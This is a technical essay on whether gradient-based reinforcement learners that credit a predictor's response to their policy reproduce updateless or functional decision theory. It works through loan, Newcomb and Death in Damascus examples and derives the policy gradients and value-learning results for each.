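# Does crediting a predictor's response to the policy amount to updateless or functional decision theory?

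## The question and the ideas it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by rewarding it. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more reward. Decision theory, a much older field spanning philosophy, economics and statistics, is the study of which choice is rational for an agent with given beliefs and aims.

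In most settings the two subjects fit together without difficulty. The difficult settings contain a predictor, meaning any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy as well as on the action taken. A bank that looks into an applicant's habits before lending is a predictor, and so is an opponent who has read a program's code before playing against it. Often the predictor has already responded by the time the agent acts. Since at least Robert Nozick's 1969 paper, decision theorists have disagreed about whether the agent should then take that response into account.

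Two fairly recent theories, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), hold that an agent should take into account the predictor's response to its policy. Some learning algorithms also do this in a sense, because they credit a policy both with what its actions earn and with how the predictor treats an agent that has that policy. Whether such an algorithm does what UDT and FDT prescribe depends on the algorithm, the predictor and, more than one might expect, what "does what they prescribe" means.

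### A learner and a predictor

Take an agent whose policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, the parameters (in a neural network, the weights). Write $f(\pi)$ for the predictor's behaviour when it faces policy $\pi$, and $V(\pi, b)$ for the expected reward of following $\pi$ while the predictor behaves in manner $b$. The ex ante value of the parameters is then

$$J(\theta) = V(\pi_\theta, f(\pi_\theta)).$$

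"Ex ante" means that the expectation comes before any observation, with the predictor responding to this very policy. The parameters enter $J$ twice, once through the agent's own behaviour and once through the predictor's, so the chain rule gives the derivative two terms:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \left.\frac{\partial V(\pi_\theta, b)}{\partial \theta}\right|_{b=f(\pi_\theta)} + \left.\frac{\partial V(\pi_\theta, b)}{\partial b}\right|_{b=f(\pi_\theta)} \cdot \frac{d f(\pi_\theta)}{d\theta}.$$

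The first term is the partial gradient, which measures how reward changes when the policy's action probabilities change and the predictor's behaviour stays fixed. The second term is the predictor's response, which is the rate at which reward changes with the predictor's behaviour, multiplied by the rate at which that behaviour changes with the policy. Their sum is the total derivative.

A toy loan example shows that the partial gradient and the response term can have opposite signs. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to the agent and repaying it costs 4. Once the agent has the money, it repays with probability $p$, which is its only parameter. The lender first runs a copy of the agent's policy once and makes the loan if the copy repays, so it lends with probability $b = p$. Then $V(p,b) = b(10 - 4p)$ and $J(p) = 10p - 4p^2$. The partial gradient is $-4b$, which equals $-4p$ here, and the response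 term is $10 - 4p$. At $p = 0.5$, they are $-2$ and $+8$.

So a learner that follows the partial gradient drifts towards never repaying. As it does, the lender lends less and less, and the reward falls to 0. The policy it converges to is ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. This idea matters more in Newcomb's problem. The total derivative, $10 - 8p$, is positive all the way up to $p = 1$, so a learner that follows it moves towards that point, where the agent always repays and earns 6.

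### Four theories of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they bring about. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, puts it as advice to choose actions that causally promote desirable outcomes, even when performing them is a sign of undesirable outcomes that they do not cause. As a formula, in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work with, the agent that has observed $x$ picks

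$$\arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big(R \mid do(\text{ACT}=a),\ \text{OBS}=x\big),$$

where $R$ is the agent's utility. The $do$ operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. It sets the action to $a$ by fiat, recomputes whatever lies causally downstream and leaves everything else as it was. The lender's decision lies upstream, so a CDT agent with the money in its hand keeps the 4. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe CDT as the academic standard, although they think it mistaken.

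Evidential decision theory (EDT) drops the surgery and simply conditions on the action, as one conditions on any other fact:

$$\arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big(R \mid \text{ACT}=a,\ \text{OBS}=x\big).$$

In EDT, the best action is the one that would be the best news. An EDT agent also keeps the 4, because the loan is already among its observations and repaying is no longer evidence for anything it wants. EDT and CDT disagree in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer 1,000,000. CDT recommends smoking, since smoking does no harm. EDT in its standard form recommends abstaining, since wanting to smoke and then doing it would be terrible news about the lesion. David Lewis called this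 kind of reasoning "managing the news", and Soares and Fallenstein count it heavily against EDT. They also object that if the agent is certain it will not take some action, conditioning on that action is undefined.

The lesion is also a useful check on the chain rule, because it correlates with smoking but does not respond to a policy. Changing an agent's probability of smoking from outside leaves its chance of having the lesion unchanged, so $df/d\theta$ is zero, the response term vanishes, and the total derivative is just the 1,000 that smoking is worth. A learner that credits a predictor's response therefore has no tendency to manage the news as EDT does, since it gives no credit for correlation alone.

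UDT began with Wei Dai, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives an input $X$ (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output $Y$. Dai models the world as a program, or one of several candidate programs, that contains the algorithm as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. Choosing $Y$ fixes what happens wherever the algorithm or a logically equivalent routine runs on $X$, including in a predictor's simulation of the agent. Dai's rule is to return the output with the highest expected utility over all the ways the programs might then run. He points out that the algorithm does no explicit Bayesian updating. It uses the input to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, and never rules out possibilities because they conflict with what it sees.

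Dai (2010), in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, then changed the rule so that the algorithm chooses its whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once, because outputs chosen one at a time can fail to coordinate with one another. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote both versions out formally. With $\pi$ for a mapping, $E$ for a complete history of how the programs run and $U$ for utility, the revised rule is

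$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_E M(\pi, E)\, U(E),$$

after which the agent answers any input $x$ with $\pi^*(x)$. Here $M(\pi, E)$ is the probability that history $E$ occurs if the algorithm implements $\pi$. Dai called the part that supplies these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and said openly that nobody knew how to build it. The revised rule is the one that LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the forum's reference entry, gives as the definition: the best agent is the one with the best policy by its prior beliefs. In the loan case the mapping "repay" is worth 6 and the mapping "keep the money" is worth 0, so a UDT agent repays, even with the money already in its hand.

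FDT reaches the same answer by a route closer to CDT's. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to regard its decision as the output of a mathematical function, one that may have other instances elsewhere, and to choose as if setting that output wherever the function is computed:

$$\text{FDT}(P,G,x) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big(R \mid do(\text{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big).$$

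$P$ is the agent's probability distribution. The underlined expression on the right is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for whatever its algorithm returns on these inputs. An FDT agent intervenes on this output rather than on a physical act, as in CDT. It also doesn't condition on $x$, but uses it only to select which output to set. So when an FDT agent holding the loan considers keeping the money, it imagines that the lender's copy of it would default too and that the lender would not have made the loan.

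Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the copy and the agent subjunctive dependence. In their example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, though neither influences the other. If two calculators merely happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in this way. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, so a scribe who copies down a calculator's result depends on it both causally and subjunctively. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, sets out the same idea.

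The weak spot is the graph $G$, which has to record what depends on the function's output. If a function returns "repay" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, so an agent who considers what would happen if it returned "keep" is reasoning from an impossible premise (philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles). Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of this reasoning and no general method for working out $G$, which the formula takes as given.

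It is not entirely clear how far UDT and FDT differ. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over whole policies, which brings it very close to Dai's revised rule. The theories still differ on hypotheticals. The LessWrong entry quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's causal-style graphs and hopes for something closer to EDT's conditioning, applied to logical facts.

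Neither theory is orthodox. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, remarks that academic decision theorists, unlike many readers of LessWrong, have not taken FDT very seriously. Part of the disagreement is about how to judge a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a way of choosing by how well agents who choose that way do on average, which is exactly what $J$ measures for a given policy. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that this measures rationality, since a predictor can make irrational people rich. Someone who agrees with Schwarz could therefore accept every match between $J$ and FDT and conclude only that the learner has learned to act in a way that does well on average.

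### Three meanings of "amounts to"

Suppose a learner that follows the total derivative ends up repaying its loans. Saying that its training amounted to UDT or FDT could mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the trained agent acts as UDT or FDT recommends in each situation. One can check this by computing payoffs. The claim is also easy to satisfy, because many things lead to repayment, including a hand-written fixed rule.

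A stronger claim is that the training evaluates the same counterfactual, or "what if". Testing this claim requires comparing what each calculation varies and what it lets change as a result. The partial gradient varies the agent's behaviour and holds the lender fixed, as CDT does. The total derivative varies the policy and lets the lender respond. FDT varies the output of a function and lets every other computation of that function change to match, including the lender's copy. In the loan case, the total derivative and FDT let the same things change, but the derivative measures the effect of a slight change in $p$, while FDT compares repaying outright with keeping the money outright.

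FDT and the learner reach this result differently, though. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their own theory, FDT′, whose agent asks what would happen if it used some other decision function in place of its own. They reject it as no easier to use, because the predictor has modelled the function the agent really uses, and the agent would still have to imagine the predictor responding to a function the agent doesn't use. In training, the algorithm changes $\theta$, so the agent actually has a new policy, and the lender runs a copy of it. Nobody has to reason from an impossible premise. The learner still has to find out how $f$ changes, either from a model of the predictor or from trials with slightly different policies, but that is an empirical problem, whereas FDT's is a logical one.

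The strongest claim is that the trained agent itself reasons as UDT or FDT describes, meaning that it represents the predictor, considers alternative policies and picks one because of how the predictor would respond. Nothing in the loan example supports this. The trained agent there is a single number, $p = 1$, and the learning algorithm, which is outside the agent, did all the calculating about the lender during training. A larger agent might well learn to reason about lenders, but repaying the loan would not show that it had.

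Yudkowsky and Soares draw a related distinction between three ways to read their own decision formulas: as a constraint on an agent's hypothetical probabilities, as advice about how to build hypotheticals from a model of the world, or as a step-by-step procedure for a person or machine to carry out. Decision problems with explicit payoffs can test whether a learner arrives at the same policy as the formula and whether its gradient evaluates the same counterfactual. Whether an agent carries out the procedure depends on its internal workings and needs a separate argument.

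### From a learning rule to a standard of choice

One obstacle remains even for the weakest claim: a learning rule and a decision theory are different kinds of thing. A learning rule is a procedure for changing a policy. In its simplest form it reads

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{dJ}{d\theta},$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size, and it has a starting point, a speed and a place where it happens to stop. A decision theory is a standard for choosing. Soares and Fallenstein say that the idealised decision process they are after could not actually be run; its purpose is to specify what the best decision *is*. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, likewise keeps the ideal theory of choice apart from the question of what to program into an AI. For the programmer, he notes, it is a fair reply that a given puzzle will never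 come up in practice. The ideal theory has no such excuse. A learning rule is on the programmer's side of that line, since its gradients come only from problems that occur in training.

To compare the two one needs a bridge, and $J$ supplies it. Let $Q(E \mid \pi)$ be the probability that the training environment produces history $E$ when the agent follows $\pi$ and the predictor responds to $\pi$. The ex ante value of a policy is then

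$$J(\pi) = \sum_E Q(E \mid \pi)\, U(E),$$

taking the reward of a history as its utility. This is McAllister's expression for UDT with $Q$ in the place of $M$. If the two agree for every policy and every history, the sums are the same function, and the highest point of $J$ is the policy that UDT selects. In words: UDT's prior has to equal the training distribution, including the predictor's response to policies that the agent never ends up with, and both have to range over the same set of policies. The corresponding result for FDT needs the version that ranges over policies, and a graph $G$ that makes the predictor depend on the agent's function in just the way that $f$ describes.

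Each of these conditions can fail. On the prior, go back to the smoking lesion. Training sets the policy from outside, so under $Q$ a policy of smoking carries no information about the lesion. A UDT agent whose $M$ came from conditioning on the habits of the general population might treat the same policy as evidence of disease, and abstain. (Taking the training distribution as the prior also has odd consequences once an agent has observed which branch of a gamble it is in, as counterfactual mugging brings out.)

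The result can depend on which policies are allowed. Suppose the lender now runs two copies of the agent's policy and makes the loan unless both default, so that $b = 1-(1-p)^2$. Then $J(p) = (2p - p^2)(10 - 4p)$, and its maximum is no longer at $p = 1$ but near $p = 0.74$, where it is about 6.56, compared with 6 for always repaying. A gradient learner with an adjustable $p$ can find that mixture. McAllister's version of UDT assigns one definite output to each input, so it gets only 6 unless the designer lets "repay with probability 0.74" count as an output.

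Even when every condition holds, the equality concerns only the maximum of $J$ and doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent will reach it. Gradient ascent increases $J$ from its starting point and stops where the gradient is zero. In problems that reward coordination between actions, $J$ can be well below its maximum there.

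## Newcomb's problem: what each gradient learns

Newcomb's problem has no such trap, because its ex ante value is a straight line. In the usual story, an agent faces a transparent box holding \$1,000 and an opaque box holding either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both boxes brings \$1,000 more than taking only that one. But if the predictor is fairly accurate, one-boxers tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand.

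Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use a version with smaller numbers:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 15 | 5 |

Bell and colleagues' predictor reads the agent's policy, not the action the agent will take. If the policy one-boxes with probability $x$, the opaque box is full with probability $x$, whichever action the agent then draws. They think such a predictor is more realistic for AI systems, which can act pseudo-randomly even when someone with the source code can work out the probabilities.

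### Two terms with opposite signs

Let $b$ be the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing earns $10b$ on average and two-boxing earns $5 + 10b$, so

$$V(x,b) = x \cdot 10b + (1-x)(5 + 10b) = 10b + 5(1-x).$$

The predictor sets $b = x$, which gives the ex ante value

$$J(x) = 10x + 5(1-x) = 5 + 5x.$$

Always two-boxing earns 5 and always one-boxing earns 10. The derivative splits as follows:

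$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}}_{-5} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial V}{\partial b}\cdot\frac{db}{dx}}_{10 \,\cdot\, 1} = +5.$$

The partial gradient is $-5$, because one-boxing gives up the 5 in the transparent box and leaves the opaque box unchanged. The response term is $+10$, because the opaque box is full more often when the policy one-boxes more often. Neither number depends on $x$, so from any starting point a learner that follows the total derivative moves towards one-boxing, and one that follows the partial gradient moves towards two-boxing.

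Under CDT, which also holds $b$ fixed, two-boxing is better by 5 for every value of $b$, so a CDT agent doesn't need to estimate the predictor's accuracy.

### Why plain REINFORCE two-boxes

It would be natural to suppose that a "policy gradient" method follows the gradient of $J$, since $J$ is the value of the policy. The best-known such method, REINFORCE, doesn't do so here. REINFORCE runs the policy, records each action and the reward that came with it, and weights the gradient of the action's log-probability by the reward. With $x$ itself as the adjustable parameter, the gradient of the log-probability is $1/x$ for one-boxing and $-1/(1-x)$ for two-boxing. The average of the estimate is then

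$$x \cdot \frac{1}{x} \cdot 10x \;-\; (1-x)\cdot\frac{1}{1-x}\cdot(5+10x) \;=\; 10x - (5 + 10x) \;=\; -5.$$

This is the partial gradient. To see where the other 10 has gone, take $x = 0.5$, where the four combinations of action and box are equally likely:

| Agent takes | Opaque box | Reward | Weight from the action | Weight from the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | full | 10 | +2 | +2 |
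| One box | empty | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Both boxes | full | 15 | −2 | +2 |
| Both boxes | empty | 5 | −2 | −2 |

REINFORCE credits only the draw that the agent itself makes, its action. Multiplying each reward by the action's weight gives 20, 0, −30 and −10, which average to −5. But the policy's parameter also sets the odds of a second random draw, the prediction. Multiplying each reward by the prediction's weight gives 20, 0, 30 and −10, which average to +10. An estimator that credits both draws averages +5, which is the total derivative.

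The mathematics behind REINFORCE doesn't require this omission. Baxter and Bartlett's *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* starts with the general score-function method, which differentiates the log-probability of everything random that depends on the parameters. If the reward also depends directly on the parameters, the method adds the reward's own gradient. The formula can be written using only the policy's action probabilities if what happens next is a fixed function of the action taken. That assumption holds in a standard reinforcement learning problem but fails in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box depend on $x$ and not on the action. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, a common way to reduce noise, doesn't correct the omission because, as Baxter and Bartlett note, it leaves the average of the estimate unchanged.

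A learner that starts at $x = 0.5$ earns 7.5 on average. Each update makes two-boxing more likely, because it earns 5 more than one-boxing with the box's contents fixed, but also lowers the chance of a full box. The average reward therefore falls steadily to 5. The estimator is working correctly, but it measures something other than the slope of the reward curve.

One way to recover the missing 10 is to model the predictor. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives a gradient for environments whose rewards and transitions change with the policy. It contains the ordinary policy-gradient term, a term for how the policy shifts the transition probabilities, and the gradient of the reward function. Newcomb's problem has only one state, so the transition term is zero. The average reward is $10x$ for one-boxing and $5 + 10x$ for two-boxing, and both increase with $x$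 at a rate of 10. Adding that 10 to the ordinary term's −5 gives the total derivative. Computing these rates requires a differentiable model of how the predictor responds.

The other way is to try nearby policies and compare their average rewards. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, build an algorithm on such a two-point estimate. Here, a policy with $x = 0.6$ earns 8 on average and a policy with $x = 0.4$ earns 7, so the estimated slope is $1/0.2 = 5$. The learner needs no model of the predictor, but the predictor must respond to each trial policy before the rewards count. The learner also needs many rounds, because single rewards vary so much that even with 1,000 rounds of each policy, the measured difference of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.25.

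### Learners that value actions

REINFORCE adjusts action probabilities directly. Value-based learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, instead keep a running estimate $Q$ of the reward each action brings in each state, and choose actions with high estimates. Bell and colleagues study how these algorithms behave when a predictor is present.

Their framework is the Newcomblike decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, both rules can also depend on the whole policy. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, whereas an opponent in game theory picks its best reply to the agent's strategy.

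The motivating example is a self-driving car whose engineers compare careful and aggressive driving by having it choose between them at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. Careful driving does better in the test because the reduction in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once a large fleet drives carefully every day, people learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off, as has reportedly happened with real vehicles. The experiment measured only a partial gradient, because randomising by day, which is normally the right way to isolate the effect of an action, also removes the effect of being known to have a policy.

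In Newcomb's problem, a value-based learner's estimates approach $10x$ for one-boxing and $5 + 10x$ for two-boxing. Because two-boxing is always 5 ahead, the learner shifts towards it, and the estimates fall to 0 and 5. The central theorem of Bell and colleagues generalises this. If a learner ends up choosing only the actions it rates highest, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down, then any policy it settles on must be ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. If the policy kept taking an action that was worse than another given that policy, accurate estimates would show this, and the learner would move away. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box. (It is also performatively stable, which is equivalent in a one-state problem.) These learners therefore cannot settle on the optimal policy.

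A learner has to keep trying every action to estimate all of their values accurately. Bell and colleagues also prove a version for learners that may stop trying some actions. In that version, the policy only has to satisfy the weaker condition that the actions it does take are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action satisfies this trivially, including constant one-boxing. Suppose a learner tries two-boxing a few times early on, finds the opaque box empty and records a value of 5. It then turns to one-boxing, comes to earn 10 a round, and never tries two-boxing again. Its estimate of 5 is now wrong, since two-boxing would earn 15, but the error keeps it on the best policy. With better exploration, it would end up two-boxing and earning only 5 a round.

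Bell and colleagues find that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment is continuous, meaning that small changes in the policy make only small changes in rewards and transitions. They regard continuity as realistic, since a predictor that estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling will respond smoothly to them. But their result doesn't guarantee that the ratifiable policy is worth having or that a learner will reach it.

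The partial gradient and the response term can agree even when a predictor reads the policy, as they do in Death in Damascus, which Bell and colleagues take from Gibbard and Harper. The agent chooses between two cities, and Death has gone to one of them after reading the agent's policy. Avoiding Death pays 10 and meeting him pays 0. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability $x$, Death goes there with the same probability, and $J(x) = 20x(1-x)$. The best policy is an even mixture, worth 5, and it is also the only ratifiable one. Both terms equal $10(1-2x)$, so following either one leads to the even mixture.

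Even so, an "ε-greedy" learner can never settle, because it almost always picks its top-rated action, with an occasional random one, and so never mixes evenly. A "softmax" learner, which picks an action more often the higher it rates it, does better. Bell and colleagues ran softmax learners on an asymmetric version of the problem, in which the best and only ratifiable policy is to flee to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this policy as long as they shifted slowly enough towards always picking their top-rated action.

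Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that keeps exploring almost surely never settles on any policy in the Repellor Problem, a three-action game they constructed. The game's only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. Near that mixture, each action earns a bonus proportional to its own probability, so a slight increase in an action's probability raises its reward, which leads the learner to choose it even more often.

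A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that softmax learners never converge in this game, and their simulations support this. Wins and losses are equally likely, so if each has probability $w$, then $J = -9w$. Always playing rock always draws and earns 0, the best possible result. But it isn't ratifiable, because paper would win against an opponent who always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, which gives $w = 1/3$ and earns −3, the worst result any policy can get.

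Bell and colleagues consider learners that come close to always choosing a single favourite action at any moment, even if the favourite keeps changing. They show that all the actions such a learner takes for a lasting share of the time must yield the same reward when the agent always takes them. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 5, so such a learner can't alternate between the two in any lasting proportion.

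A learner can converge without trouble to a ratifiable policy that is much worse than the optimal one. In another two-action example from Bell and colleagues, both actions carry a penalty of $100(x - \tfrac12)^2$, where $x$ is the probability of the first action, and the first action gives an extra reward of 1. The optimal policy is $x = 0.505$, with an expected reward of about 0.5. But the first action is always better by 1 once the policy is fixed, so the partial gradient is $+1$ everywhere and leads to $x = 1$, where the expected reward is −24. In Newcomb's problem, a defender of CDT can use Schwarz's reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. The result here is harder to excuse because the penalty was almost entirely avoidable, although Bell and colleagues point out that philosophers still disagree about whether rational choices have to be ratifiable.

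These theorems cover only value-based methods, and Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to later work. The REINFORCE calculation above shows that switching to a policy-gradient method would not by itself have changed the answer in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues do mention an alternative that would in principle change it. A learner could predict reward as a function of the whole policy, instead of learning a value for each action, and would then be estimating $J$ itself.

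### Searching over whole policies

An agent that already knows $J$ needs no gradient. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that searches over policies explicitly. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision under two kinds of uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over the possibilities when it has sensible probabilities for them, and when it has no basis for probabilities, it keeps a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by the worst of them. The paper's agent computes a value for each policy in a grid of candidates, allowing the environment to depend on the policy, and draws its action from the best one.

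Their Newcomb's problem has 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent box, and the predictor has an adjustable accuracy $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. When the policy one-boxes with probability $p$, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

$$b = p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is just $p$, as in the version of Bell and colleagues. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.5 whatever the policy, so the predictor is guessing. ("Accuracy" has its everyday meaning only for policies that always do the same thing. Against a policy that mixes evenly, even a predictor with $\alpha = 1$ matches the action only half the time.)

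The agent's simulated choices switch from two-boxing to one-boxing at $\alpha = 0.55$. The total derivative gives the same threshold. The ex ante value is $J(p) = 10b + (1 - p)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = 10(2\alpha - 1) - 1 = 20\alpha - 11,$$

which is zero at $\alpha = 0.55$. Below that point, the predictor responds too weakly to make up for the 1 in the transparent box. Above it, one-boxing wins. Exactly at the threshold, every policy earns 5.5. The partial gradient is −1 throughout, so a learner that follows it two-boxes even against a perfect predictor.

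With $M$ in the opaque box and $m$ in the transparent one, the same calculation gives a threshold of $\alpha = \tfrac12 + m/2M$. This is 0.75 for the payoffs of Bell and colleagues. For the traditional payoffs of a million and a thousand it is 0.5005, so one-boxing is the better policy once the predictor is slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Aryal and colleagues present the result as infra-Bayesian decision theory choosing the optimal action "for the correct reason". That fairly describes the search, which evaluates each policy together with the prediction it produces. But the experiment shows little about learning or infra-Bayesianism. The designers give the agent all four payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and say that this leaves nothing to learn. Because the agent knows its environment exactly, it has no rival hypotheses to consider, and the worst case is just the expected value.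 Any program that computed $J$ at points on a grid and took the largest value would also switch at 0.55.

### What one-boxing rules out

In Bell and colleagues' version, UDT with the training distribution as its prior assigns a value of 10 to one-boxing and 5 to two-boxing. FDT assigns the same values if the predictor works by computing the agent's decision function. Allowing mixed policies doesn't change either theory's choice, because the expected payoff is linear in the probability of one-boxing and therefore highest at an endpoint. So UDT, FDT and a learner that follows the total derivative all one-box.

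EDT usually takes one box too. If an agent expects to be either a committed one-boxer or a committed two-boxer, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full. Varying the predictor's accuracy doesn't separate EDT from the others either. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the box is full with probability $\alpha$ given one-boxing and $1 - \alpha$ given two-boxing. EDT therefore compares $10\alpha$ with $10(1-\alpha) + 1$, and these are equal at $\alpha = 0.55$ too.

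The "usually" is needed because EDT's verdict depends on what the agent already knows about itself. Suppose the agent is certain that its policy one-boxes with probability $x$. The prediction and the action are separate draws from that policy, so the action gives no further evidence about the box. EDT then compares $10x$ for one-boxing with $5 + 10x$ for two-boxing, and takes both boxes. Philosophers make a related argument, the "tickle" defence, that an agent that examines its own beliefs and desires closely enough can break the correlation between its act and the prediction, and that EDT and CDT then agree. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the defence works for some ways of modelling rational deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest.

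When an agent only partly knows its own policy, EDT's choice can depend on the payoffs. An agent that considers every value of $x$ from 0 to 1 equally likely should think the box is full with probability 2/3 if it one-boxes and 1/3 if it two-boxes. With the payoffs of Bell and colleagues, EDT then values one-boxing at about 6.7 and two-boxing at about 8.3, so the agent two-boxes. With the traditional payoffs of a million and a thousand, the same beliefs lead it to one-box. The total derivative favours one-boxing in both cases, regardless of what the agent believes about $x$.

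How a learner groups its experiences also matters. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that doing whatever high rewards have followed in similar past problems leads to EDT. Bell and colleagues explain why their value-based learners, which also repeat what has been rewarded, give a different result: in work like Oesterheld's, the learner assigns values to the thing it chooses, such as a policy, whereas their learners choose policies but assign values to actions. A learner that compares its record as a constant one-boxer with its record as a constant two-boxer finds a reward of 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. If it instead compares one-boxing days with two-boxing days under a single mixed policy, it finds two-boxing ahead by 5. If the predictor foresees the action itself, comparing days also gives 10 for one-boxing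 and 5 for two-boxing, and even plain REINFORCE learns to one-box.

One-boxing after training is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows any particular decision theory. The agent may have been trained on the total derivative, it may have faced a predictor that foresaw its actions, or it may have stopped trying the second box too early. To distinguish UDT and FDT from EDT, we need a problem in which the agent learns something before it acts, so that its choice gives it no new evidence about what has already happened.

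## What the predictor can read: weights, samples, random seed or source code

Bell and colleagues' predictor has access to the agent's probability of one-boxing. Another predictor might have less information, such as the results of only one or two trial runs, or more, such as the random numbers the agent is about to use. If only the predictor's access changes and the payoffs stay the same, with 10 in a full opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, the ex ante value $J$ can remain unchanged while REINFORCE learns to make the opposite choice.

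*Total stochastic gradient algorithms and applications in reinforcement learning* (Parmas, 2019) keeps track of this by representing the whole computation as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The total derivative is a sum over all paths from the parameter to the reward, where each path contributes the product of the derivatives along its arrows. Newcomb's problem has a path through the agent's action, which contributes −5, and a path through the prediction, which contributes +10.

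The rule leaves open how to estimate each contribution. A pathwise estimator differentiates every step along the path, so every step must have a usable derivative. A score-function estimator such as REINFORCE skips everything between the random draw that it credits and the reward. (Parmas calls estimators of this sort "jump" estimators.)

### Reading the probabilities from the weights

Suppose the predictor computes $x$, the agent's probability of one-boxing, from the weights and then fills the opaque box with probability $g(x)$. In Bell and colleagues' version, $g(x) = x$. The total derivative of expected reward with respect to $x$ is $10g'(x) - 5$. REINFORCE gives the $-5$. Differentiating through the predictor gives the $10g'(x)$, if the designers know $g$ or the learner can fit it to data.

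Whether one-boxing more often raises the expected payoff depends only on the slope of $g$, which must be above 1/2 at the current policy $x$. A learner might therefore know precisely that the box is full 80% of the time and still not know whether to one-box more or less often. To find the slope, it must have followed several different policies. Repeated retraining, which Chen and Huang describe as the usual method in earlier work on policy-dependent environments, doesn't use the slope. It freezes the environment as it responds to the current policy, finds the best policy for that frozen environment, deploys it and starts again. In Newcomb's problem, this method arrives at two-boxing in the first round.

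The predictor may also respond abruptly. Suppose it fills the box whenever $x$ is at least 1/2. Then $J(x) = 15 - 5x$ from 1/2 upwards and $J(x) = 5 - 5x$ below. The best policy is an even mixture, worth 12.5, but the derivative is −5 on both sides of the step. A learner that starts at $x = 0.9$ improves from 10.5 to 12.5 as it moves down to 1/2. Its next small step drops the reward to about 2.5, and it then continues to two-boxing, which earns 5. If the predictor filled the box only when $x > 1/2$, there would be no best policy, because the reward approaches 12.5 as $x$ falls towards 1/2 but is only 2.5 at 1/2 itself. Bell and colleagues note that discontinuous problems can lack an optimal policy for this reason.

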